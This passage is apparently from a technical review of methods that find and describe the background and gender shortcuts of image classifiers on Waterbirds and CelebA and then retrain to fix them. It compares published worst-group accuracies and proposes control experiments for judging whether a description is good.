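DEXTER's average accuracy is only 0.4 points above its worst-group accuracy, and people without blond hair make up about 85% of the data. Accuracy on both non-blond groups must therefore be within about a point of the worst. When a network does almost equally well on every group, its worst-group accuracy depends on how readily it answers "blond" as well as on how it handles blond men, since answering "blond" too often causes more mistakes on the large non-blond groups.

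The CelebA averages give a more precise comparison, because they cover 19,962 test photographs and have a standard error of about 0.2 points. DEXTER's average is 1.5 points below B2T's, or about 300 more mistakes. DEXTER's lead of 0.9 points in worst-group accuracy would amount to fewer than two photographs if blond men were the worst group for both networks. Someone choosing between the two might therefore reasonably prefer B2T's network.

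### Group balancing and a stronger baseline

*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* compares training methods more fairly, although none of them use words. One team ran every method itself, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. It ran each combination five times and chose among them using the true groups in the validation data. The worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

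| Training | True groups in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 |
| Drawing each class equally often | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Drawing each group equally often | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

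Ordinary training does far better here than in the UNBOX comparison. Against these baselines, B2T's gain would fall from 28.1 to 5.2 points on Waterbirds and from 42.7 to 10.7 points on CelebA, and JTT no longer beats ordinary training. The best Waterbirds setting for ordinary training used batches of only four images and stopped after about 257 epochs on average. A wider search over settings may explain some of the improvement, but Sagawa and colleagues also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy and reached only 63.7%.

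Cutting groups to equal size works surprisingly well given how much data it discards. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 training images, and still reaches 89.1%. On CelebA, it keeps 5,548 of 162,770. The team suggests that the tasks may be too easy, or that methods which reweight all the data use it poorly. In either case, a description that identified only a few hundred suitable Waterbirds images could be useful, so a high score does not require every image to be in the right group.

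The true validation groups mattered more than the true training groups. When the team chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of using the validation groups, ordinary training lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks. Group DRO with every true training group but no validation groups averaged 65.6%, while ordinary training with true groups only in validation averaged 73.5%.

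The "true groups" column in the UNBOX comparison therefore leaves out an important use of labels. Bayasi and colleagues similarly criticize debiasing methods that need no group labels in training for depending heavily on validation labels for tuning.

### How inferred groups can match oracle groups

B2T scores higher than group DRO with oracle groups, which seems odd because B2T's groups contain errors that oracle groups do not. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in the benchmark's annotations may explain the result.

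This is plausible for CelebA. Its training images include about 16 blond women for every blond man, so even a low error rate among the women could put many wrong images in the men's group. If annotators had marked just 1% of the blond women as men, those women would make up about a sixth of the images labelled as blond men. CLIP might sort some of these faces more accurately. Relabelling the blond men by hand and repeating both runs would test this.

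The explanation is weaker for Waterbirds, where B2T's lead is larger. The benchmark's makers pasted the backgrounds themselves, so they knew the kind of scene each came from. But a photograph of a lake may show mostly trees, and the bird may cover part of the water. CLIP sorts such a picture by what is visible, which could be more useful for training than the name of the scene.

Differences in tuning could also account for the result. Published scores for group DRO with the same true groups range from 87.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 86.9% to 90.0% on CelebA. The 91.4%, from Sagawa and colleagues, is higher than the Waterbirds scores of B2T, DEXTER and UNBOX. If the UNBOX comparison had used that figure, only LADDER would have beaten the oracle on Waterbirds. B2T's leads of 0.8 and 0.4 points are much smaller than either range and could be due to chance.

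Correcting the inferred groups may not improve the score much either. The first network in CNC correctly identifies the background for 94.7% of Waterbirds images and the gender annotation for 84.0% of CelebA images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these guesses with true labels, worst-group accuracy rose only from 88.5% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.8% to 89.2% on CelebA.

Label errors reduced accuracy much more on a version of coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour almost always matches the class. When a quarter of the true colour labels were replaced at random, CNC's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, and JTT's from 78.4% to 43.6%. The small loss on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore can't be assumed for other data.

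### Why oracle group DRO is not an upper limit

Bayasi and colleagues describe group DRO as an upper bound on performance because it uses labels that their own method, Debiasify, does not. Yet they report that Debiasify beats it by 2.49 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Debiasify clusters features from an early layer of the network, then trains the network so that the clusters within a class resemble both one another and that class's features in a deeper layer. The comparison uses ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50 behind most of the scores above, so its absolute accuracies are not directly comparable with those scores.

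A method that uses no group labels can beat group DRO because the smallest group has so few training images that the network with the lowest worst-group training loss may not generalise best.

Other methods use the same labels differently and sometimes score higher than group DRO. Given true groups, CNC beats group DRO by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 points on CelebA in Zhang and colleagues' runs, but these leads are too small to mean much. Cutting the groups to equal size gave a score 2.0 points higher than group DRO's on Waterbirds and 1.3 points lower on CelebA. Last-layer retraining with true groups, which Ghosh and colleagues compared with LADDER, scored within three points of group DRO's results in the UNBOX comparison on both benchmarks.

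Anyone who has true group labels can still train with a method that doesn't use them, so the best possible score with the labels cannot be lower than the best possible score without them. If a method without group labels reliably beats group DRO, then group DRO was not making the best use of the labels. Group DRO with true labels (oracle group DRO) is still a useful reference for B2T, DEXTER and UNBOX because they use the same algorithm with inferred groups. To measure how much inferred groups lower the score, one team would have to run group DRO with both kinds of group, using the same settings, the same rule for choosing a network and several random seeds.

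## Control experiments on whether the score follows the quality of the description

If worst-group accuracy measures the quality of a description, it should fall when the description gets worse. A proper check would substitute a deliberately bad description and keep the same CLIP model, training settings and rule for choosing a network. Several published experiments are similar, but none of those described below runs the whole retraining test with an unrelated description.

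### A meaningless word added to a good one

Kim and colleagues argue in their appendix that a poor keyword does no harm, because a word unrelated to the task divides the images at random and random subgroups do not change the outcome of group DRO. To check this, they sorted the CelebA training images with "face" as well as "man" and retrained the classifier.

| Keywords | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
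|---|---:|---:|
| man | 90.37 ± 0.32 | 93.02 ± 0.31 |
| man and face | 90.00 ± 0.96 | 93.15 ± 0.20 |

The difference in worst-group accuracy is less than one photograph out of the 180 blond men in the test images. But the description still contained "man". If "face" divides each group $g$ into random halves $h$, each half has about the same average loss as the whole group, so

$$\max_{g,h} L_{g,h} \approx \max_g L_g ,$$

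and group DRO has nearly the same objective as before. CelebA also makes this an easy test, because half of its 1,387 blond men is still almost 700 images. A random split on Waterbirds would leave 28 waterbirds on land in each half, which a network could memorise more easily.

Using "face" alone would be a different experiment. If it divided the images at random, the groups would differ only by class, and group DRO would do little more than balance the two classes. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* reports 82.9% on CelebA and 86.1% on Waterbirds from drawing each class equally often. That paper used a wider search over settings than Kim and colleagues did, so their procedure might give lower figures. Even so, a meaningless description could score far above the 47.7% and 62.6% that B2T reports for ordinary training.

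### A related attribute in place of the right one

In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues made the group labels worse. They replaced "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four distracting attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours give $2^6 = 64$ groups.

With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the true gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. The inexact labels therefore kept about 84% of the gain over ordinary training. The loss of 7.8 points corresponds to about 14 photographs if blond men were the worst group. The experiment does not show how much of that loss came from using lipstick as a substitute and how much from the extra groups.

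A failure description based on this attribute would be "blond people without lipstick". It covers nearly all blond men, which is why it helps in training, but it could mislead an engineer into collecting more pictures of blond women without lipstick.

### Why imperfect groups can be enough

A calculation with the Waterbirds training images shows how group DRO can tolerate labelling errors. Suppose a labeller recognises 95% of the 56 waterbirds on land and wrongly adds 2% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water to the same pseudo-group.

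| True background | Images | Labelled "land" | Labelled "water" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Land | 56 | 53 | 3 |
| Water | 1,057 | 21 | 1,036 |
| Total | 1,113 | 74 | 1,039 |
| Share labelled correctly | | 72% | 99.7% |

More than a quarter of the images in the "land" pseudo-group don't belong there, but all 21 of them are waterbirds with the correct class label, so they dilute the group without teaching the network anything false about birds. If each of the four groups has a quarter of the weight in training, true waterbirds on land receive about 18% of the total, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training.

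The pseudo-group's average loss also stays high. If a share $\pi$ of its images is correct, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pseudo}} = \pi L_{\text{land}} + (1-\pi) L_{\text{water}} .$$

In the earlier example of a group DRO update, the loss was 1.20 for waterbirds on land and 0.10 for waterbirds on water. The mixed group then has a loss of 0.89. This is still the highest of the four groups, ahead of 0.60 for landbirds on water, so the mixed group's weight grows fastest. Its loss would fall below 0.60 only if the labeller misplaced more than about 6% of the waterbirds on water.

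The result depends on how rare the group is. If the labeller finds a fraction $r$ of $a$ rare images and misplaces a fraction $f$ of $b$ common ones, the share labelled correctly is

$$\pi = \frac{ra}{ra + fb} .$$

CelebA has a similar ratio of blond men to blond women, and the same error rates would give 74%. If only one in 200 images of a class belonged to the rare group, the figure would be 19%. A labeller that works well enough on the two benchmarks could therefore fail on data with a rarer problem.

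### Studies of group DRO with uncertain or missing labels

The lipstick experiment fits this calculation, since a rough substitute for the true groups preserved most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues' result on coloured digits also fits it. Replacing a quarter of the colour labels at random lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 27 points. When labels in the majority are wrong that often, the mislabelled examples outnumber the true members of a rare group.

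*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives each training image a probability of belonging to each group instead of a single group label. This method, PG-DRO, beat group DRO by 1.3 points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA. If blond men were the worst group, the difference is only about two photographs, but it suggests that uncertain labels need not lower the score. B2T discards this uncertainty and labels each image as either land or water, even when the two are nearly tied.

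Missing labels did much more harm in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). The figures below are worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 45 |
| Group DRO with all group labels | 83 | 80 |
| Group DRO with part of the group labels | 44 | 40 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO with incomplete group labels scored 16 points below ordinary training, which uses none. The retraining test has no missing labels, because CLIP puts every image in some group. The result is still evidence against any general claim that group DRO tolerates bad group information. Flipping Waterbirds labels at known rates would test the calculation directly, but none of these studies did so.

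### DEXTER's comparison of word lists

In the DEXTER paper, Carnemolla and colleagues compare four word lists by how well the resulting pseudo-groups match the true ones. DEXTER normally repeats its search to find each new word. An alternative that takes less computation is to run one search and take the 5 or 10 words that came up most often.

| Word list | F1, class 0 | F1, class 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
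| DEXTER, one word from each search | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| B2T | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| DEXTER, 10 most frequent words of one search | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| DEXTER, 5 most frequent words of one search | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The table omits the name of the dataset, which is probably Waterbirds, since DEXTER has no words for class 0 of CelebA. The scores for class 0 are not very informative, because marking every landbird as "on land" would already score 0.97 if F1 treats the bias-aligned images as positives.

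The class 1 scores do separate better lists from worse ones. If they refer to waterbirds on land, and every list finds 95% of these birds, an F1 of 0.76 means that about 3% of the waterbirds on water are in the wrong group, and an F1 of 0.66 means that about 5% are. Both are below the 6% at which the mixed group would stop having the highest loss in the example. The frequency-ranked words might therefore score almost as well after retraining, despite sorting the images less accurately. Carnemolla and colleagues report no retraining with those words, so their table shows that the words affect the groups but not whether they affect worst-group accuracy.

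Their CelebA result is a kind of accidental control. Two of DEXTER's four words for blond hair, "person" and "head", do not name a gender, yet its worst-group accuracy of 91.3% is the highest CelebA score in the paper's comparison. The averaging of word vectors may explain this. Apart from a common scaling factor, an image's similarity to the average of four word vectors is

$$\tfrac14\big(s_{\text{woman}} + s_{\text{girl}} + s_{\text{person}} + s_{\text{head}}\big).$$

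If "person" and "head" fit every face about equally well, they add nearly the same amount to every image. "Woman" and "girl" then determine the order of the images, although the two vague words can still shift the cut-off between groups.

### Good and bad keywords in CLIP prompts

Kim and colleagues also tested keywords without retraining a model. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird". They added keywords to these prompts, averaged the resulting vectors for each class, and assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average. They tried one set of keywords with positive CLIP scores and another with negative scores. All figures are percentages.

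| Words added to the prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.3 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 85.2 |
| The benchmark's group names | 53.7 | 78.0 | 76.7 | 87.0 |
| Negative-scoring keywords | 45.4 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 88.0 |
| Positive-scoring keywords | 61.7 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 87.2 |

Here the score does change with the keywords, and the two sets differ by 16.3 points on Waterbirds. Specific words also score higher than the correct but general group names. This is B2T's best evidence that its choice of words matters.

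It is less clear how the keywords help, because both classes receive the same ones. If CLIP's vector for a prompt were the sum of a class part $u_c$ and a keyword part $v_k$, the average for class $c$ would be $u_c + \bar v$. The shared $\bar v$ would cancel when CLIP compared the classes, apart from small effects of scaling. The gain must therefore come from how CLIP combines the words, for example from how it represents a waterbird in a forest.

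The two keyword sets also differ in the kinds of things they name. On Waterbirds, the positive words mostly name places and things around the bird, while the negative ones include "bird" and "species". Irrelevant places such as "kitchen" would make a better comparison. The sets are also not cleanly separated, because the positive CelebA set includes "face", which Kim and colleagues chose as a meaningless word in their retraining experiment. The score for "face" is −0.28 in the main text and 0.06 in the appendix.

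Small changes in wording can have effects of similar size. *Cross-Modality Debiasing* (Pang, Hoang and Zhou, 2024) reports worst-group accuracies of 61.1% and 70.6% on CelebA for two sets of prompts that differ only in whether they begin with "photo" or "a photo". Kim and colleagues average over many templates, which should reduce this sensitivity. Repeating their test with several random sets of keywords would show how much sensitivity remains.

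### Descriptions of the wrong attribute

The experiment by Pang and colleagues comes closest to replacing a good description with a wrong one. They use a repair called L-DRO instead of group DRO. It inserts a small network, an adapter $A$, after CLIP's image encoder $I$ and trains only the adapter. Training needs no class labels, only a set of contrasting phrases $t_1, \dots, t_s$ such as "a photo of a male people" and "a photo of a female people". With $T$ as CLIP's text encoder, the loss for an image $x$ is

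$$1 - H\Big(\operatorname{softmax}_i\big(A(I(x)) \cdot T(t_i)\big)\Big) - \eta \,\cos\big(I(x), A(I(x))\big) .$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the adapted image fits every phrase equally well, so training removes the described attribute from the image's vector. The last term, weighted by $\eta$, keeps the new vector close to the original.

Pang and colleagues trained adapters with phrases about different attributes of CelebA faces, then measured worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair. They defined the groups by gender in one set of tests and by age in another.

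| Attribute in the phrases | Worst group by gender | Worst group by age |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (CLIP without an adapter) | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Male or female | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 69.4 ± 1.7 |
| Old or young | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 84.3 ± 1.6 |
| Attractive or not | 73.9 ± 1.7 | 79.6 ± 1.7 |
| Straight or wavy hair | 67.7 ± 2.2 | 72.1 ± 1.8 |

The matching attribute does best in both columns. Most of the others score close to CLIP without an adapter or slightly below it. "Attractive" helps with the age groups, perhaps because CLIP associates attractiveness with youth.

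The score also depends on wording, which complicates this result. The 84.3% for age came from the combined phrases "old, not old" and "young, not young". With plain "old" and "young", the score was 74.5%, below the 79.6% for attractiveness. For gender, replacing "female, male" with "male, not male" lowered the score from 79.2% to 37.8%, far below the 70.6% of CLIP without an adapter, although both pairs name the right attribute. A correct description can therefore score low with this repair because CLIP handles the phrase badly.

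B2T and DEXTER use CLIP differently, to sort images by similarity, so the same phrases might not fail with those methods. In their table, Pang and colleagues score several descriptions on several sets of groups, and this design would still be useful for testing B2T and DEXTER.

### Keywords before and after a repair

Another way to check a description is to repair the classifier and search for its failures again. Kim and colleagues did this by comparing B2T's keywords for classifiers trained with ERM and with group DRO. With group DRO, "man" disappeared and "forest" remained. "Bamboo forest" and "bamboo" disappeared from the Waterbirds list, and the score of "beach" fell from 2.45 to 1.15.

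According to the appendix, both classifiers came from the code repository for group DRO. The repaired ones therefore appear to have learned from true group labels rather than from groups based on B2T's words. If so, the comparison tests whether B2T detects a repair made by other means, not whether its description leads to a good repair.

The repair on Waterbirds may also have been incomplete. It used a learning rate of 0.001, which matches the standard settings of Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group with those settings. If the repaired classifier still got nearly a quarter of waterbirds on land wrong, "forest" would be a correct keyword for its failures.

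### Vague and exact words

One objection to the retraining test is that a vague description can score as well as an exact one, because the score depends only on how the description divides the images. On Waterbirds, "green surroundings" and "blue surroundings" might separate land from water well enough, since the backgrounds are forests, lakes and oceans. An engineer would learn more from "bamboo forest", but the score might be the same. Published results also suggest this. UNBOX used one word for each background, "branch" and "water", and scored only 2.1 points below B2T, which used eleven words. The difference is about 13 test images.

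The best reply is that the benchmark is at fault. If every green background is a forest, no measurement on these images can show whether the classifier fails because of the colour or the trees. The test can still reject a description that names an unrelated attribute. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, for example, phrases about hair texture failed.

This is a good reason to use the test as a rough filter, but it does not justify ranking methods by a difference of one or two points. Scoring finer groups would help. Waterbirds includes both bamboo and broadleaf forests, and scoring them separately would show whether "bamboo forest" is a better description than "forest". The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, or about 320 for each kind of forest if they are evenly divided.

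### A bias in the data or a failure of the model

A more serious objection is that the test measures the accuracy of a new network, not of the classifier the description is about. A description of the data's bias will therefore score well whether or not the original classifier has the problem.

On CelebA, B2T no longer finds "man" for blond hair after group DRO, which may be correct for the repaired classifier. But if someone submitted "man" as a description of that classifier's failures, it would still score about 90% on the retraining test. An accurate description of a different failure would probably score lower, because its pseudo-groups would not separate men from women.

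The same problem affects failures that come from how engineers trained a particular model. Suppose a company crops its training pictures so tightly that its classifier fails on birds with spread wings. "Waterbirds in flight" would be an accurate and useful description of the failure. But the new network might never be trained on the cropped pictures, and the Waterbirds dataset has no group for birds in flight, so the score would not reflect the finding.

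Defenders of the test can reply that ordinary training on these benchmarks reliably produces a classifier that relies on the planted or known bias, so describing the data's bias also describes the model's failure. They can add that B2T's keywords changed when the classifier changed but the images stayed the same, so its descriptions do depend on the model.

This reply works for B2T as a search method and for the ordinary classifiers in these experiments. It does not answer the objection to the score, because "man" would get the same score whichever classifier it came from. A direct check would need two classifiers trained on the same data but with different known failures, and would test whether each description predicts its own classifier's errors better than the other's.

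### Controls that are missing

The simplest missing control is a list of random words. The UNBOX paper includes random words in all three of its tests on ImageNet classes, but its account of the retraining test mentions no such baseline. One random list would not be enough, because a pair such as "moss" and "sailor" could separate land from water by luck. Twenty lists, each with its own retraining run, would show the range of scores that the training procedure and chance matches produce on their own.

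The class names should also go through the test by themselves. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is only 50.3% with class names in the prompts, which suggests that the background influences its answers. If CLIP mistakes many waterbirds on land for landbirds, sorting images by "waterbird" and "landbird" would put those mistakes in one pseudo-group. Group DRO might then improve the worst group even though the class names don't describe a failure.

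A third control is a description written without querying the classifier. An experimenter could ask a language model where a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds would go wrong, and it might well mention backgrounds. If its answer scored about 90%, the high scores of B2T, DEXTER and UNBOX would be no evidence that their searches had extracted any information from the classifier.

The DEXTER experiments on ImageNet classes include a similar control for a different task. Carnemolla and colleagues also generated pictures from descriptions written by ChatGPT, and the classifier assigned 59.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 64.7% for pictures generated from the class name alone and 75.4% for those generated from DEXTER's words. DEXTER led ChatGPT by 21.8 points on classes whose main internal features respond to incidental cues and by 9.3 points on the other classes, which is some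 evidence that DEXTER learns from the classifier itself. Running the same comparison in the retraining test would need only the class names and ChatGPT's descriptions as additional inputs.

All of these runs should use the same CLIP model, training settings and rule for choosing a network, and the same prompts where possible. Adding known rates of error to the true group labels would provide a scale for interpreting the results. For example, one could assign 0%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the waterbirds on water to the wrong group and retrain several networks at each level. If the score barely changed between 0% and 5%, it could not distinguish DEXTER's best word list from its frequency-ranked ones.

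## Other repairs, and data with several or unknown biases

Group DRO uses a description only to sort the training images. Other repairs use the text more directly, as training examples or as prompts for generating new images. Some researchers have also tested their repairs on data with several biases, or with biases that nobody has annotated.

### Training on sentences instead of photographs

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, Hao Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DrML, which repairs a classifier using only sentences. It works only for classifiers built on CLIP or a similar model. In these, a small network, often a single linear layer, turns CLIP's vector for a photograph into a class. The network can also classify CLIP's vector for a sentence such as "a photo of a gull in the forest".

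A sentence and a matching photograph need not get the same answer, because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors form two separate clusters. Let $x$ be the vector of a photograph, $y$ the vector of its caption, and $g = x - y$ the gap between them. The theory behind DrML requires $g$ to be the same for every pair and perpendicular to all the image vectors, which must also average to zero. Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w$. Any part of $w$ that points along $g$ makes no difference to the answers on photographs, but it adds to the penalty on large weights, so training removes it. That leaves $w \cdot g = 0$, and

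$$w \cdot x = w \cdot (y + g) = w \cdot y .$$

The classifier then gives the same answer for the photograph and its caption. The proof covers linear classifiers trained with a regularised quadratic loss.

Real CLIP vectors meet these conditions only roughly. On MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the cosine between an individual pair's gap and the mean gap averages 0.70. A linear classifier trained on the photographs to recognise 80 kinds of object had an F1 score of 0.68 on photographs and 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the mean image vector from the images and the mean text vector from the captions raised the caption score to 0.62. The paper also reports 96% agreement between the predictions for photographs and captions, but a classifier with random weights reaches 86%.

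DrML finds failures by combining attributes from a list into sentences and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them. The list for Waterbirds includes "ocean" and "bamboo forest", two of the scenes the benchmark's makers used as backgrounds, so it contained the right answer from the start. For waterbirds on land, the classifier's accuracy was 32.6% on the sentences and 32.3% on photographs.

The predictions were much worse for a classifier of coloured shapes that had seen only orange triangles and green squares in training. Its predicted accuracy on pink triangles, based on the sentences, was 50%, but it classified 98.6% of the actual images correctly. The paper still counts this as a correctly identified failure.

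Zhang and colleagues repair the classifier by training it further on sentences that describe the failing slices. The table gives accuracies in per cent on the four Waterbirds groups.

| Training | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original classifier | 32.3 | 65.2 | 95.5 | 99.8 |
| DrML's repair | 55.6 | 82.7 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
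| Sentences only, from scratch | 56.4 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 94.4 |
| JTT | 58.7 | 74.7 | 92.5 | 97.6 |
| Group DRO, oracle groups | 73.7 | 81.6 | 94.7 | 94.4 |

The paper concludes that DrML outperforms JTT, which is true for three groups but not for the worst one, waterbirds on land. The accuracies on that group match whole numbers of photographs out of 133, the group's size in the validation data, so JTT's lead is only four photographs. Group DRO's lead over DrML is 24 photographs, which is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

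All the new training data here is text, but the choice of words may matter less. A classifier trained from scratch on all the sentences, without singling out any failure, did as well on waterbirds on land as the one repaired with sentences about the failing slices. But it did worse on the other three groups, where the targeted repair did less damage.

DrML cannot repair an ordinary ResNet-50, because the model's internal features have no matching text vectors. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) builds on the same transfer between images and text, and uses CLIP to diagnose vision models through language.

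### Captions as prompts for new pictures

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a line of separation between a classifier's correct and incorrect answers. For each class, they take the CLIP vectors of validation images and fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two sets of points with as wide a margin as possible. It gives each image a score

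$$h(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b ,$$

where a low score means that the original classifier will probably get the image wrong. B2T compares the average vectors of the two sets, whereas this method fits the direction $w$ that best separates them.

The caption comes from a list of candidates. If $t_c$ is the vector of a candidate such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass" and $r$ is the vector of "a photo of a cat", the program scores the direction

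$$d_c = \frac{t_c - r}{\lVert t_c - r \rVert}$$

and picks the candidate with the lowest score. Subtracting $r$ removes what the caption has in common with the whole class. For cats in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method chose white cats on grass as hard and cats indoors as easy.

Jain and colleagues then used the hard captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion and generated 100 pictures per class. They added these to the original training images and retrained the classifier's last layer. They repeated the procedure with pictures from the easy captions and from general captions such as "a photo of a cat". Pictures from the hard captions raised accuracy on real images resembling those captions more than pictures from the general captions did. Pictures from the easy captions had no advantage over the general ones on real images resembling the easy captions.

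This is better evidence about the words than most retraining tests provide, because only the caption changes between runs and each run adds the same number of pictures. The measurement still depends on CLIP. CIFAR-10 has no labels for white cats on grass, so the researchers used the test images that CLIP ranked closest to the caption. The repair also lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 77.8% with the hard captions and to 78.4% with the general ones.

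The researchers tried another repair, which does not use the captions. They used a version of CelebA where the task is to tell young people from old, and the training images include four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. They doubled the weight of every training image that their separator marked as hard, and compared this with doubling the weight of the true minority groups.

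| Training | Young men | Old women | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 56.8 | 54.2 | 79.5 |
| Double weight, separator's choice | 59.0 | 56.8 | 79.6 |
| Double weight, true minority groups | 60.0 | 56.9 | 79.7 |

The separator does nearly as well as the true labels. But even the true labels raise accuracy on the worst group by less than three points, so this repair cannot show much difference between a good slice and a mediocre one.

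The method also found a bias the researchers had not planted. In a set of chest X-rays, the images the separator marked as hard in the "no effusion" class (no fluid around the lungs) looked blurry and dark. About 60% of them were front-to-back X-rays, compared with 38% of the whole class. Hospitals often take X-rays this way when a patient is too ill to stand, so the classifier may be using the patient's position as a sign of disease.

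### Several slices in one class

A single separator finds only the most prominent failure in each class. In CIFAR-100, each of the 20 broad classes contains five narrower ones, and a classifier can do badly on more than one of them. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aquatic mammals, where the classifier was right on 54.6% of the whole class but on only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales.

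Their method, DIM, uses partial least squares, a technique that finds matching patterns in two sets of measurements. The first set is the images' CLIP vectors $x$. The second, $z$, records the classifier's answer, raw score and loss for each image at every epoch of training. DIM looks for two directions of length one, $w$ and $h$, that solve

$$\max_{w,\,h} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x)(h \cdot z)\big] .$$

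Images that lie far along $w$ therefore resemble each other and had similar histories in training. The program subtracts what this pair of directions explains and repeats the search until it has five directions per class on CIFAR-100. It assigns each validation image to the direction on which the image scores highest, and treats the resulting slices with the lowest accuracy as failures.

DIM describes a slice by retrieving captioned pictures close to the slice's direction from a large web collection and having ChatGPT summarise their captions. The repair uses the directions but not the summaries, so a mistaken summary would not change the score.

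The table shows the two lowest subgroup accuracies, averaged over classes. Breeds is a part of ImageNet with 13 broad classes, each containing ten subgroups. In the last two rows, the researchers used the slices to choose extra training images from a separate pool. "Soft groups" let an image belong partly to several slices.

| Repair | Source of slices | CIFAR-100, worst | CIFAR-100, second worst | Breeds, worst | Breeds, second worst |
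|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | none | 24.8 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| JTT | none | 26.9 | 34.6 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Group DRO | Failure directions | 26.7 | 34.5 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | DIM | 27.2 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Group DRO, soft groups | DIM | 27.2 | 38.4 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| Additional images | Failure directions | 33.7 | 41.9 | 71.6 | 79.5 |
| Additional images | DIM | 35.6 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 82.1 |

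On CIFAR-100, the choice of repair matters far more than the choice of slices. With DIM's slices, group DRO gains 2.4 points on the worst subgroup, hardly more than JTT, while additional images gain 10.8 points. Any additional images would produce some of that larger gain, but the table has no row for randomly chosen images. The earlier paper on failure directions included that comparison in a similar experiment, where adding 100 images per class raised overall CIFAR-100 accuracy from 69.6% to 71.2% when the images were selected at random and to 72.0% when they were selected using the separator.

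The slices are often wrong. DIM found 57.5% of the failing subgroups in CIFAR-100, which would be 23 out of 40 if each class has two failing subgroups. Picking two of the five subgroups in each class at random would find 40% on average, and a version of DIM that ignored the classifier's training history found 52.5%. DIM also received the true number of subgroups, which would be unknown on new data. The worst subgroups can therefore improve even when the method has missed many of them.

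### Removing harmful images without any words

D3M, from Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, repairs a classifier by deleting training images. It estimates a number $\tau(z)_i$ for the effect of training image $i$ on the classifier's confidence in the right answer for image $z$. These estimates come from the gradients of 100 classifiers, each trained on half the data. Averaging them over the validation images of group $g$ gives $\tau(g)_i$. If $\ell_g$ is the classifier's loss on that group, the training image's total score is

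$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}} ,$$

so its effect on the groups with the highest loss counts most. D3M removes the images with negative scores and retrains. A variant called Auto-D3M needs no group labels, because it divides the validation images by which training images most affect their predictions.

| Training | True groups needed | CelebA, age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds |
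|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| Auto-D3M | none | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 |

Auto-D3M scores lower than B2T on Waterbirds and on CelebA's blond-hair task. But B2T used a larger network and may have used true validation groups, so the difference does not show how much the words helped. Group DRO's 72.5% on Waterbirds is far below the scores that other teams report for it.

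The D3M paper also tests a repair based on named categories. It uses CelebA's annotations other than age and gender to find the categories of image with the lowest average scores, then deletes every training image in the five worst, which include young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Worst-group accuracy on the age task rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, compared with 75.6% when D3M chose individual images. Deleting whole categories therefore achieved about 60% of the gain. Some of the gain was lost because a category contains harmless images as well as harmful ones, and many of the harmful ones were labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey.

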